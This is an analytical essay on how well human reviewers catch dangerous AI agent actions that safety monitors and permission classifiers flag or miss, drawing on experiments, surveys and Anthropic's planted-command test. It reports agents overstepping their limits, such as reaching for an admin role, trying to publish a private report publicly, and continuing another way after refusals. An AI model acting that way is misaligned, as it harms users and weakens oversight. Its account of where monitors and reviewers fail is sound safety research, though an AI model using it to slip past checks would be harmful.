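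Likelihood alarms only help if the score is informative, and the confidence scores that Shi and colleagues studied often were not. Reviewers may also learn to ignore alerts labelled "possible". If they never open those alerts, the two bad cases among them will get through, as they would with the high threshold, but will be recorded as caught by the monitor. That could make the company feel safer than it is.

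Security teams already work with much longer queues than the one in this example. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) write in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that analysts who watch company networks for intrusions face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss critical signals. They also report that 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout. This is an opinion article repeating figures gathered elsewhere, and burnout has many causes, so it is weak evidence of how many real attacks analysts dismiss because of false alerts.

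Srikumar and Nguyen point out how much work an alert can create for a reviewer. When a monitor flags an agent that checks new clients for a bank, somebody has to decide whether the agent made a defensible judgment or a discriminatory one, which takes banking expertise and probably more than five minutes. They recommend monitoring high-stakes agents heavily and others lightly, so that reviewers don't spend attention on an agent that summarises meetings when they need it for one that assesses loans.

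Overload is not inevitable. OpenAI's internal monitor sent people only about seven conversations a day, few enough for reviewers to read them all.

### Deferring to a harsh grade

A reviewer who opens an alert still has to decide whether the monitor was right. Two recent experiments asked people to review an AI's verdict on someone else's work or statements. In one, people deferred to the AI too much, and in the other, too little. Reviewers in both could overrule the AI's judgment of a single case, though neither experiment involved a monitor watching an AI agent.

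Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, recruited 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each saw one student's exercise, a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, and a list of which of the student's five answers were correct, so the fair mark was easy to work out. It was 8 for some teachers, making the suggestion too harsh, and 2 for others, making it too lenient. The researchers randomly attributed the suggestion to a colleague or to an algorithmic grading system, and the teachers then gave their own mark.

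When the suggested mark was three points too harsh, teachers in both groups corrected roughly half of the error. Their marks were still 1.38 points from the fair one on average if they thought a colleague had made the suggestion, and 1.58 points if they thought an algorithm had, a difference of about 14%. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues put the effect of the algorithm label at 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), which makes the gap 22% larger. This percentage describes the size of the remaining error, not how many teachers corrected the mark.

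When the suggestion was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. The estimated effect was −0.11 points (interval −0.63 to 0.41), so judging by this half of the experiment alone, the effect could still be as large as the one for harsh marks. But when Goulas and colleagues analysed both halves together, the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient suggestions.

The teachers deferred to the AI even though, on average, they were somewhat unwilling to let it grade and doubted that this was ethical. In an interview for Dolan's *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (2026), Megalokonomou said that "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant". Someone who had only surveyed the teachers' attitudes would have predicted that they would correct the algorithm more than they would correct a colleague.

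Goulas and colleagues argue that the result arose mainly because teachers took harshness as a sign that the algorithm was competent. This explanation is shaky because the teachers rated the algorithm as less able than a colleague in both cases, though by a smaller margin when it was harsh. They also gave these ratings after marking the exercise, so some may have been justifying the mark they had given.

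### Resisting a lie detector

*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) found that people overruled an AI they should have followed. The 373 participants each judged ten written statements about events such as an operation, a car accident or a missed deadline. Half of the statements contained lies. A simulated AI rated each statement on a scale from certain lie to certain truth, and participants answered on the same scale. The AI was right 89% of the time for some participants and 54% of the time for others, and the researchers told participants how accurate their AI was.

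Loconte and colleagues measured accuracy by the chance that a true statement would be rated more truthful than a false one. Guessing would score 0.5. The accurate AI lie detector scored 0.90 alone, but people who saw its verdicts and gave their own scored only 0.76. People with the inaccurate detector scored 0.57, not significantly better than the 0.54 it scored alone.

This is unsurprising, since earlier research suggests that unaided people tell lies from truth at about chance level. A reviewer who combines a good AI verdict with their own near-random judgment will usually make it less accurate. Participants didn't realize how poorly they detected lies, and those who thought they were better than the AI moved further from its verdicts (a correlation of 0.34).

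They also resisted accusations more than acquittals. When the accurate AI called a statement a lie, people moved about 17 points towards truth on a 100-point scale. When it called a statement true, they moved less than 3 points the other way. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume honesty by default and are reluctant to accuse someone wrongly. The experiment can't separate these two reasons, because it had no group without an AI, and calling someone a liar had no consequences for that person. Someone who believes that most people tell the truth would answer the same way without any reluctance to accuse.

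The claim in the title, that people reject *confident* accusations in particular, is weaker than it looks. Very confident verdicts lie at one end of the scale, so someone who ignored the AI and always answered near the middle would deviate most from those verdicts and would seem to be rejecting confidence. The experiment therefore isn't good evidence that likelihood alarms put people off when they state a high likelihood.

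### What decides which way people err

In both experiments, people were readier to soften a verdict than to toughen one. Participants in Loconte and colleagues' lie-detector experiment resisted an AI's accusations more than its acquittals. In Goulas and colleagues' experiment, teachers ended up further from the fair mark when the suggestion was too lenient (1.8 to 1.9 points) than when it was too harsh (1.4 to 1.6), whether it was labelled as coming from an algorithm or a colleague. The results can seem contradictory because Goulas and colleagues compared these two labels, and teachers accepted harsh suggestions more readily from the algorithm. The algorithm label weakened the teachers' leniency but did not reverse it.

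If that reading is right, which way reviewers lean depends largely on what the verdict would do to somebody, and less on the fact that a machine gave it. When an alert is about an AI agent, few people will feel that they owe the program the benefit of the doubt, but the verdict still affects people. A programmer whose session has paused can resume work by dismissing the alert, so they have a reason to find it false. A security reviewer who will have to explain any breach has a reason to confirm it. The two could easily give opposite verdicts on the same flagged deletion even if they have the same opinion of the monitor.

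Reviewers may also be more likely to follow a verdict they asked for than one they were shown automatically. Loconte and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by von Schenk and others in which people were reluctant to accuse anyone without an algorithm's support. People who chose to consult the lie detector followed its accusations more often than people who were shown its predictions automatically. Asking for a verdict may commit a person to using it, or those who asked may already have been suspicious. Reviewers of AI agents are more like the people who were shown predictions automatically, because few of them choose whether to see each alert.

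Reviewers can also misjudge how much a monitor's verdict adds to what they already know. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. A programmer who finds a command suspicious and then sees that the classifier flagged it may also treat the flag as independent evidence. The flag should add only slightly to the programmer's worry if the same alarming word prompted both the suspicion and the flag, but much more if the classifier used something the programmer hadn't noticed.

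A fairly simple experiment could test how much the consequences of confirming or dismissing an alert affect reviewers' judgments. Reviewers would judge the same set of alerts about an agent's commands, some true and some false. The experimenters would tell half the reviewers that each alert they confirm stops a colleague's urgent work, and the other half that each alert they dismiss is recorded under their name. If the first group dismisses more true alerts and the second confirms more false ones, a company could change which errors its reviewers make by changing what it holds them responsible for, without changing the monitor.

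## Whether people catch what the monitor misses

A reviewer who checks the same commands as a monitor adds protection only by stopping dangerous ones that the monitor passed. The reviewer's overall catch rate can be a poor measure of this because it includes commands the monitor would have stopped anyway. In August 2026, Anthropic published enough data from its test with planted commands to calculate both the overall rate and the rate for commands the monitor missed.

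### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

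The testers blocked 143 of the planted commands (13.6%), and Claude Code's classifier blocked 937 of them (89.0%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

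The testers caught 14.6% of the commands that the classifier also caught, but only 5.2% of those it missed. If every command had needed approval from both, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, which is about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

Catching those six extra commands would cost more than it saves. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, as in the earlier examples, 1,053 dangerous commands are mixed in with about a million harmless ones, and somebody has to answer a prompt for nearly all of them. At five seconds a prompt and $1 a minute, that takes almost 1,500 hours and costs about $88,000. If each dangerous command does $5,000 of damage, stopping six saves $30,000.

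The testers blocked about 17% of the planted commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate didn't change with the length of the session. The testers' decline looks like the fatigue in Turan's model, though the model's reviewers start out fully reliable and these testers started far below that. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people, and those whose sessions ran past 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start.

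The testers' hit rate is also hard to interpret because Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands they refused. In everyday use, people refuse 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands about that often, refusing 5% of harmful ones late in a session was hardly better than chance.

### Why two miss rates can't simply be multiplied

Two checkers miss *independently* if a miss by one doesn't change the chance that the other misses. The chance that both miss is then the product of their miss rates. The testers missed 86.4% of the commands and the classifier missed 11.0%, so if their misses were independent, we would expect 9.5% of the commands, or about 100 of the 1,053, to get past both. The actual number was 110. Misses are *correlated* when they coincide more often than they would if they were independent.

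If the testers' misses had been independent of the classifier's, they would have been expected to catch 16 of the classifier's misses, but they caught six. Those ten extra misses mean that the correlation removed most of the small contribution the testers could have made.

If Anthropic planted a different command for each tester, chance would produce a gap this large less than one time in 100. But Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. If there were only a few, all 116 of the classifier's misses could have come from one or two commands that also happened to look innocent to people. The evidence for a correlation would then be much weaker, and the 5.2% would mostly reflect those commands.

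Engineers met the same problem when they ran several versions of a program side by side, hoping that the versions would not all fail at once. Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 that even independently developed versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, as *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* recounts. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* discusses the explanation that the chance of failure varies with the conditions. When some inputs are hard for every version, one version's failure is a sign that the input was hard, so the others are more likely to fail too.

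Suppose there are 1,000 dangerous commands, 500 plain and 500 disguised. A monitor misses 2% of the plain ones and 20% of the disguised ones, or 110 in all. Each of the three reviewers below misses half of the dangerous commands overall.

| Reviewer | Misses among plain commands | Misses among disguised commands | Commands that both monitor and reviewer miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good at both kinds | 50% | 50% | 55 |
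| Weak where the monitor is weak | 20% | 80% | 82 |
| Strong where the monitor is weak | 80% | 20% | 28 |

A company that tested each reviewer alone would find the same 50% hit rate and predict 55 misses in each case. If the reviewer has the same weakness as the monitor, the true number is about one and a half times the prediction. If the reviewer is strong where the monitor is weak, it is about half the prediction. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* likewise finds that versions developed by different methods can, in theory, do better than independent ones. Triage depends on this better-than-independent result, which a company can't get just by choosing reviewers with a high hit rate.

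Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues that an imperfect AI can still make a laboratory safer. In Radpour's example, a researcher notices 80% of hazards and an AI assistant notices 70%. Radpour multiplies their miss rates, 20% and 30%, and concludes that both will miss only 6% of hazards. But with those rates, the share that both miss could be anything from zero to 20%, and at 20% the AI notices nothing that the researcher overlooked.

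Radpour acknowledges that correlated errors are the most dangerous case, but expects few of them when an AI only advises, because software doesn't get tired or become used to danger. That is a good reason to expect the AI to keep working when the researcher is tired, but it doesn't help with a hazard that is hard for both to recognise. The argument also depends on the researcher looking as carefully as before, and Radpour accepts that complacency can undermine this.

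Once a person knows the monitor's verdict, the two may miss the same things. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, modelled how a person and a computer aid together read X-ray films for cancer. Unlike most work on human reliability, they focused on whether the person and the machine fail on the same films. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, in *Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?*, later described operators who fail to react to a danger because the computer has raised no alarm. The monitor's miss then helps to cause the person's miss, even if the person would easily have recognised the danger alone.

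Anthropic's table can't include this effect, because the testers never saw the classifier's verdicts. Testers who knew the classifier had already passed a command might have caught even fewer than six of the 116. People who inspected circuit boards that a robot had already checked found fewer of the defects the robot had missed than people who worked alone, though the evidence for the difference was weak.

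### How far the testers resemble working programmers

Anthropic was testing its own product shortly before making it the default. It recorded the testers' decisions, but the result also depends on which commands count as clearly dangerous. If those commands mainly represent the kinds of danger the classifier is designed to recognise, the result would make the classifier look better than it is.

The testers were also not working in their own codebases, so they would have lost nothing from a deletion. By the rule for when another look is worth the effort, a tester who knew this had almost no reason to read the prompts. A programmer whose own work is at stake has more reason to read them, and might catch considerably more than 13.6%.

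The testers' unfamiliarity with the project matters even more for how often they and the classifier miss the same commands. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined from real sessions, the classifier misjudged what the user had consented to. Programmers know what they meant by their own requests, but testers in an unfamiliar environment have much less to go on. The test therefore removed the main reason to expect a person and the classifier to miss different commands. A programmer at work may be more like the reviewer in the example who is good at catching what the monitor tends to miss.

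In other experiments, people caught far more of what the automation missed: 95% of the failures that the miss-prone aid passed in the gauge experiment by Dixon and colleagues, about two-thirds of the defects the robot left unmarked, and 39% of the silent defects that passed the tests in the Python study. Those participants knew the automation could miss things, and finding what it missed was part of their job. Anthropic's testers were answering prompts that interrupted another task, which is also how most people encounter permission prompts. The 5.2% is more plausible as an estimate for habitual approval than for deliberate inspection.

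Anthropic compared two checkers working separately, so the test can't show whether careful programmers become less careful once the classifier is introduced.

From May to June 2026, Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to such use of their data. An AI model graded how severe the harm in each session was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Severe harm started at about the level of deleting rows from a live database. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap held at every level of severity Anthropic tested.

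Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose the safety systems flag 100 of every 1,000 manual sessions but 250 of every 1,000 auto mode sessions, perhaps because auto mode sessions run longer. Each mode would then have about six harmful sessions per 1,000. The two percentages alone don't rule this out, though Anthropic may have other data that do.

Users had also chosen their mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in the kind of work they did. Some of the harm in manual sessions may have come from commands nobody reviewed, since by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let certain shell commands run without a prompt. The figures suggest that manual mode, as people use it in practice, is no safer than auto mode. They are weaker evidence of how well people judge the prompts they do see.

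### How practitioners decide on permission requests

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission requests and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default, with some choosing more than one answer. One interviewee said that having to click every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster.

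Most of them use rules of thumb to decide how much attention to give a request. They check more carefully if it would write or delete data, or raise the agent's privileges (76.6%), or if they didn't expect it (63.6%). They are less willing to approve requests that don't fit the task (67.3%), and more willing to approve requests that only read data (98.1%) or come from an agent working in an isolated environment (82.2%). This roughly matches the inspection rule, since people look harder where the loss or the chance of a problem is greater.

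But these rules of thumb can miss the same things as a monitor. Claude Code's fixed rules also treat reading a file as mild and let the agent do it without asking. A command that reads a file of passwords changes nothing on the machine, so both the software and a hurried person may let it through. Many practitioners would object if they noticed, since 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. To notice, they would have to read the file's name, which 31.8% said they check.

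A third of the respondents (33.6%) said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. More than half (55.1%) said they grant permission more readily when safeguards constrain risky actions. This second group comes close to saying that a monitor changes how they review requests, although "safeguards" could equally mean a sandbox or a backup. Their behavior may be sensible, since a safeguard that covers the requested action makes approval less risky, but the survey can't show whether people relax only as much as the safeguard justifies.

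One interviewee's experience also shows a limit of any test with a single planted command. After the interviewee refused several of an agent's requests, the agent stopped asking and carried on another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. A reviewer who catches one dangerous command may still have to recognise a later attempt that doesn't trigger a prompt.

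Many developers who say they carefully review an agent's finished code still approve some of its actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers about both habits. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The difference was not significant. The seven types included running destructive commands, reading secret files and connecting to outside services.

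This measure counts a developer as careless if they often approve even one type of action without close review, so it makes hasty approval look more general than it is. For individual types, the share of developers who did this ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Even so, developers who reviewed code carefully were no more careful about actions in general than other developers, and some damaging actions leave no trace in the code they review.

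Developers who inspected the line-by-line code changes were an exception. They were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that the list of changes gives people something concrete to check before they approve. But people who read such lists may simply be careful about most things.

Of the developers who knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. Reading about incidents is unlikely to make people careless, but developers who give their agents more freedom may see more go wrong. A survey taken at one time can't show whether the knowledge or the lighter review came first.

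The percentages are rough because both surveys rely on self-reports. Wu and colleagues also had to discard a large share of their responses, many because people had finished implausibly fast. Still, a notable number of respondents admitted to habits that reflect badly on them.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) used records from the code-sharing site GitHub to follow 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents in 2025. These reviewers approved 30.1% of the pull requests in the earlier half of their reviews and 36.8% in the later half. Their comments on specific lines of code fell from an average of 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. In the same projects, approval of pull requests written by people fell between January and June.

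Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than a reasonable growth in trust, because reviewers who approved more also commented less. That argument is weak because reviewers mostly comment on things they want changed, so better code would produce more approvals and fewer comments even if reviewers read just as closely. The agents received updates during the period, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality.

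Their better evidence is that approval followed each reviewer's own experience more closely than the calendar date. If better agents were the only cause, new reviewers should have become more approving along with experienced ones. But a person's number of past reviews rises with the date, so the two effects are hard to separate. The records are compatible with the decline Anthropic found within sessions, but only planted failures could show that these reviewers were missing more.

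### When a monitor asks and people say yes

A monitor can also catch a bad action and pass it to a person who then approves it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions involving email, a trip to the airport and travel plans. Eleven actions were needed for the user's request, and the other seven went beyond it, for example by buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages or announcing the trip publicly.

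Some participants approved or refused each action themselves. Others had an automated reviewer, an AI model that let some actions through and asked the participant about the rest. A third group first set standing rules for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. For each, they chose whether the assistant could always go ahead, had to ask, or was never allowed to act.

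The automated reviewer made its decisions before the experiment, and they were the same for everyone in that group. It referred all seven excessive actions to participants, along with three necessary ones, and allowed the other eight. Because it missed no excessive actions, the experiment can't show whether people catch what a monitor misses, but it does show how they respond to correct alerts.

| | Approval of every action | Automated review | Own standing rules |
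|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person, on average | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Excessive actions that people approved when asked | 96 of 238 (40.3%) | 142 of 308 (46.1%) | 133 of 199 (66.8%) |
| Excessive actions that went ahead, with or without a prompt | 96 of 238 (40.3%) | 142 of 308 (46.1%) | 148 of 245 (60.4%) |

Yan reports no statistical test comparing automated review with approval of every action, and the counts don't show a reliable difference. The gap is 5.8 percentage points, with a rough 95% interval from −3 to +14. The true uncertainty is larger because each person made seven of the decisions. People with the automated reviewer may have been slightly more lenient or slightly stricter than people without it.

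Participants with the automated reviewer had good reason to be stricter. Yan had told them that the assistant would handle actions it judged to fit the request and ask about those it was unsure of. Seven of the ten actions they were asked about were excessive, compared with seven of 18 for people who were asked about every action. A prompt was therefore much more likely to involve an excessive action under automated review, but participants did not refuse noticeably more often. They took longer over each prompt, about 12 seconds compared with eight, though this could be because the reviewer had already handled the easy cases. The automated reviewer did focus people's attention on the doubtful actions, as it was meant to, but there was no clear improvement in what they stopped.

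Participants with the automated reviewer used some judgment in what they approved. They approved nearly nine in ten of the necessary actions they were asked about, judging by how many went ahead, and almost half of the excessive ones. If the reviewer had blocked every action it passed to them, it would have stopped all seven excessive actions, but also three that the user needed.

Approving an excessive action isn't always a mistake. Calling the airport to confirm the flight went beyond the request, but most people in every group allowed it. Excluding that call, approval rates for excessive actions fall to 32% among people who had to approve every action, 40% under automated review and 61% under standing rules. A user who had forgotten travel insurance might also welcome an offer of it. Yan's experiment measures whether people keep an assistant to its original task, which is a looser standard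 than whether they stop something clearly dangerous.

The group with standing rules let through the most. These participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions during the day. Their 66.8% rate is hard to compare with the other rates because they saw a prompt only where their rule was "ask". People who strictly opposed an action could have blocked it beforehand, leaving more permissive people to answer the prompts. But this selection can't explain the whole difference, because when actions that a rule automatically allowed or blocked are also counted, 60.4% of all excessive actions in this group went ahead.

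The groups were also not entirely random, because 19 of the 35 people with standing rules were recruited later, for this group only. Among the 94 early participants, whom Yan's software assigned at random, people with standing rules still blocked 25 percentage points less than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 10 to 40), so the later recruits don't account for the result. In the full sample, the difference between standing rules and automated review was smaller, and it was no longer significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

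Yan can't say why people with standing rules approved more. They may have felt that their rules had already dealt with the serious risks and that whatever remained was probably acceptable. That would be reliance on a safeguard, even though the rules mostly left the decision to them. Before the day began, participants had also said whether the assistant should ever do certain things unasked. Seventeen of the 35 later approved at least one action that they had said it should never take. People in all three groups reported having a lot of control over the assistant, with no reliable difference between those who had set rules and those who had not.

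## Which review procedures keep human checking effective, and how to measure them

In Yan's experiment, asking people to write their own permission rules made them more lenient. Several other seemingly sensible remedies have also worked less well than hoped when researchers tested them. A remedy has to make reviewers less likely to follow a monitor's mistaken alerts, or less likely to overlook a problem because the monitor raised no alert.

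In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured both errors in a simple flight simulator. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a target centred while they watched a map and four gauges. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong, but said the map and gauges never were.

The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six false instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them even though the instruments showed they were wrong. Students with the aid still did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.7 for those without it. A good procedure would keep that gain while helping people notice more of the events the aid misses.

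### Teaching reviewers how the monitor fails

In a second experiment, Skitka gave the aid to 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. The researchers told some that they could check the aid's instructions against the map and gauges, and told others that they had to. They also required a third group to check, but first explained the two kinds of error and how to avoid them. For half of the crews, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction.

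Crews that had heard the explanation followed an average of 2.59 of the six false instructions, compared with 3.31 for crews ordered to check and 3.84 for crews told they could check. The "Verify" prompt and the second person made no significant difference. Skitka reports that the explanation worked better than both other kinds of training. But if the crews were divided evenly, the published averages and spreads clearly support only the improvement over crews told they could check. The difference between 2.59 and 3.31 could easily be due to chance.

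Nothing in the experiment reduced the number of events that crews missed when the aid was silent. A likely reason is that an instruction from the aid gives people an occasion to remember the warning, and silence does not. If so, a programmer who has learned about automation bias may examine alerts more critically but still overlook a dangerous command that triggers no alert.

Training can also expose people to the failures themselves. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. During training, half of them encountered wrong diagnoses and the rest were only told that these could occur. Those who had encountered wrong diagnoses later checked more of the information needed to verify a diagnosis. With so few participants, the study is better evidence about how much people check than about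 how many errors they catch.

A company could do the same by showing programmers real commands that its classifier wrongly passed, such as the one that overwrote project history in Anthropic's "clean up the PR" case. This training takes time, and people may learn to look only for the failures they have seen.

Publishing the monitor's error rates is easier, but it is supported mostly by argument. Reviewers need the rates to work out how much checking is worthwhile, but knowing them may not make reviewers check more. The students in Skitka's first experiment thought the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. They still missed four in ten of the events it failed to announce, and the true figure would have given them a reason to check even less.

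Students who thought the aid gave more false instructions tended to make fewer errors of both kinds (correlations of −0.35 and −0.44). But they gave their estimates afterwards, and students who checked more would also have noticed more of the aid's mistakes.

### Making reviewers answer for their accuracy

Reviewers have little reason to check carefully when missing a problem has few consequences for them. Holding them accountable is meant to give them a reason. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer errors from over-relying on automation when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

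*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar result from 52 students who used an automated aid to identify targets in a simulated combat task. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but the difference disappeared among students who were held accountable.

Imposing accountability had less effect on professionals. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots in airline-type cockpits, it did not significantly change the pilots' performance. But pilots who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors. Perhaps the job had already made most of them feel responsible, so an experimenter could add little. It may also be that careful people both check more and feel more accountable, in which case a company may not be able to create that feeling.

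Holding reviewers accountable also requires someone who knows which decisions were right, because when a reviewer approves a dangerous command and nothing happens, the approval looks the same as a correct one. If a company punishes reviewers only for missing dangers, they will learn to refuse harmless commands.

### Judging a case before seeing the verdict

Reviewers who reach their own judgment first have something to compare with the monitor's verdict. Green recommended this order for government algorithms, and Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested a version of it in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Their 199 participants chose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. Some had to choose before they saw the AI's suggestion, while others had to ask or wait for it. Taken together, these designs made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions than designs that immediately showed the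 suggestion and an explanation. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most.

The bigger drawback is that reviewers have to judge every case from scratch, which is the work the monitor was supposed to save. The procedure is therefore better suited to alerts and small samples than to every command. It also depends on reviewers knowing enough to make sound judgments of their own.

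Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested people who mostly did not. Their two experiments were on scalable oversight, the field behind the triage view. A shorter account, *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), appeared at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. Participants answered two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The AI was right about three-quarters of the time. Participants knew that it was usually but not always right, and gave their own estimate before consulting it.

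In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions. After their initial guess, half of them read the AI's arguments for both answers. Everyone then questioned the AI freely. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by accepting the AI's original answer every time. Overall accuracy was 73% for people who had read both arguments and 69% for the others, but this difference was not reliable.

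The arguments did seem to help when the AI's original answer was wrong, which is when oversight matters most. In those cases, people who had read both sides were more often right. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, so the result needs replicating. Reading both sides also made people less sure of the AI in general. Since the AI was usually right, their stated probabilities were less accurate than the other group's.

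Each participant received one question that the AI had originally got wrong, and 72 of the 192 participants answered it correctly. According to the transcripts, the AI gave the right answer during the conversation in 20 of those cases. In 40, about one in five of the 192, people drew out contradictions or pieced together the truth from several replies. This works only while the AI contradicts itself, which a model with consistent false beliefs, or one that deceived the reviewer competently, might not do.

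### When research makes people surer of a wrong answer

People had much better conditions in the second experiment. Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. All saw GPT-4's answer and its reasoning. For half of them, GPT-4 also wrote a list of questions they could research to test its answer.

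The list didn't help. People with it were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%, again no better than accepting every answer. A company that paid the freelancers' rate of $17.50 per question for this checking would have gained nothing in overall accuracy. A later wave of participants received an extra $15 for each correct answer, but the group without the list scored 74% in both waves. The waves differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that rewards don't help people who lack the knowledge to judge.

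People were more confident in the AI's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. One participant who had found nothing against a wrong answer wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." But the search was often unlikely to turn up a contradiction, so finding none was weak evidence that the answer was right. Experts judged that only 39% of the suggested research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer when the AI was wrong.

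Recchia and colleagues attribute the growing confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The comments fit that explanation, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Only ten people researched the questions without seeing an AI answer, and they were not randomly assigned. The AI's wrong answers may also have been ones that a quick search appears to support. The participants' research did have some value, since they moved less towards the AI's answer when it was wrong than when it was right.

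These people were checking an AI's answers rather than a monitor's verdicts, and they knew less about surgery than a programmer usually knows about the project. But the comparison with accepting every answer should carry over to any test of a review procedure. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and others, in which people working with a chatbot had outperformed both the chatbot and people working alone. On factual questions, those who exchanged fewer messages with the chatbot did better. Participants may have answered what they knew and deferred on the rest, which would produce good scores even if they could not detect the AI's errors. Harder questions could also have led to longer conversations. Either way, a procedure that looks effective because reviewers know some of the answers will stop working when the AI can answer those questions too.

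### Reviewing plans instead of single actions

Reviewing a plan lets the user make one decision instead of dozens, while changing course is still easy. A plan is also easier than a single action to compare with what the user wanted. Anthropic's users reject plans far more often than single actions, but that doesn't show that they catch more dangerous steps this way. Nobody seems to have tested this by planting a dangerous step in a plan.

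Plan review can also miss actions that depart from the approved plan. A plan to "remove unused branches" may be reasonable while the command that carries it out deletes the wrong ones. Anthropic describes an agent that was asked to set up read-only access to billing data and tried to use a role with full administrative control. A reviewer could reasonably have approved the plan to set up read-only access. Plan review therefore needs something that compares each later action with the approved plan. A monitor is well suited to this, but someone has to test how well it makes the comparison.

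### Planting failures

Planted failures let a company hold reviewers accountable, because it knows the right answers. They may also keep reviewers searching. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. Planting makes failures less rare, so it might help reviewers catch more of the real ones. Nobody has shown this for people who review AI agents.

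The same finding means that a test with planted failures can overstate how well a reviewer performs. If real failures occur once in 10,000 commands and planted ones once in 100, the reviewer's hit rate on planted failures is probably higher than their hit rate would be in an ordinary week without them. Bainbridge's objection that operators stop trusting a system with an artificially raised failure rate also has some merit. A company can partly address this by announcing that it plants failures and revealing each one as soon as the reviewer has decided.

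The planted command must not be able to do damage. Anthropic ensured this by changing only the text that its testers saw. Real incidents are a good basis for planted cases, such as one in which an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead.

The cases also have to be new to the reviewer. When Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested Anthropic's classifier with synthetic attacks, it held back one set. Anthropic strengthened the classifier using the others, and the classifier then caught about half of the held-back attacks it had previously missed. Without the held-back set, the improvement might only have shown that the classifier recognised familiar examples. Similarly, if reviewers have discussed last month's planted failures with each other, reusing those failures may only test whether they recognise them.

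If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted failures, the measured hit rate is 70%, but with only 20 cases, the reviewer's true rate could be quite different by chance.

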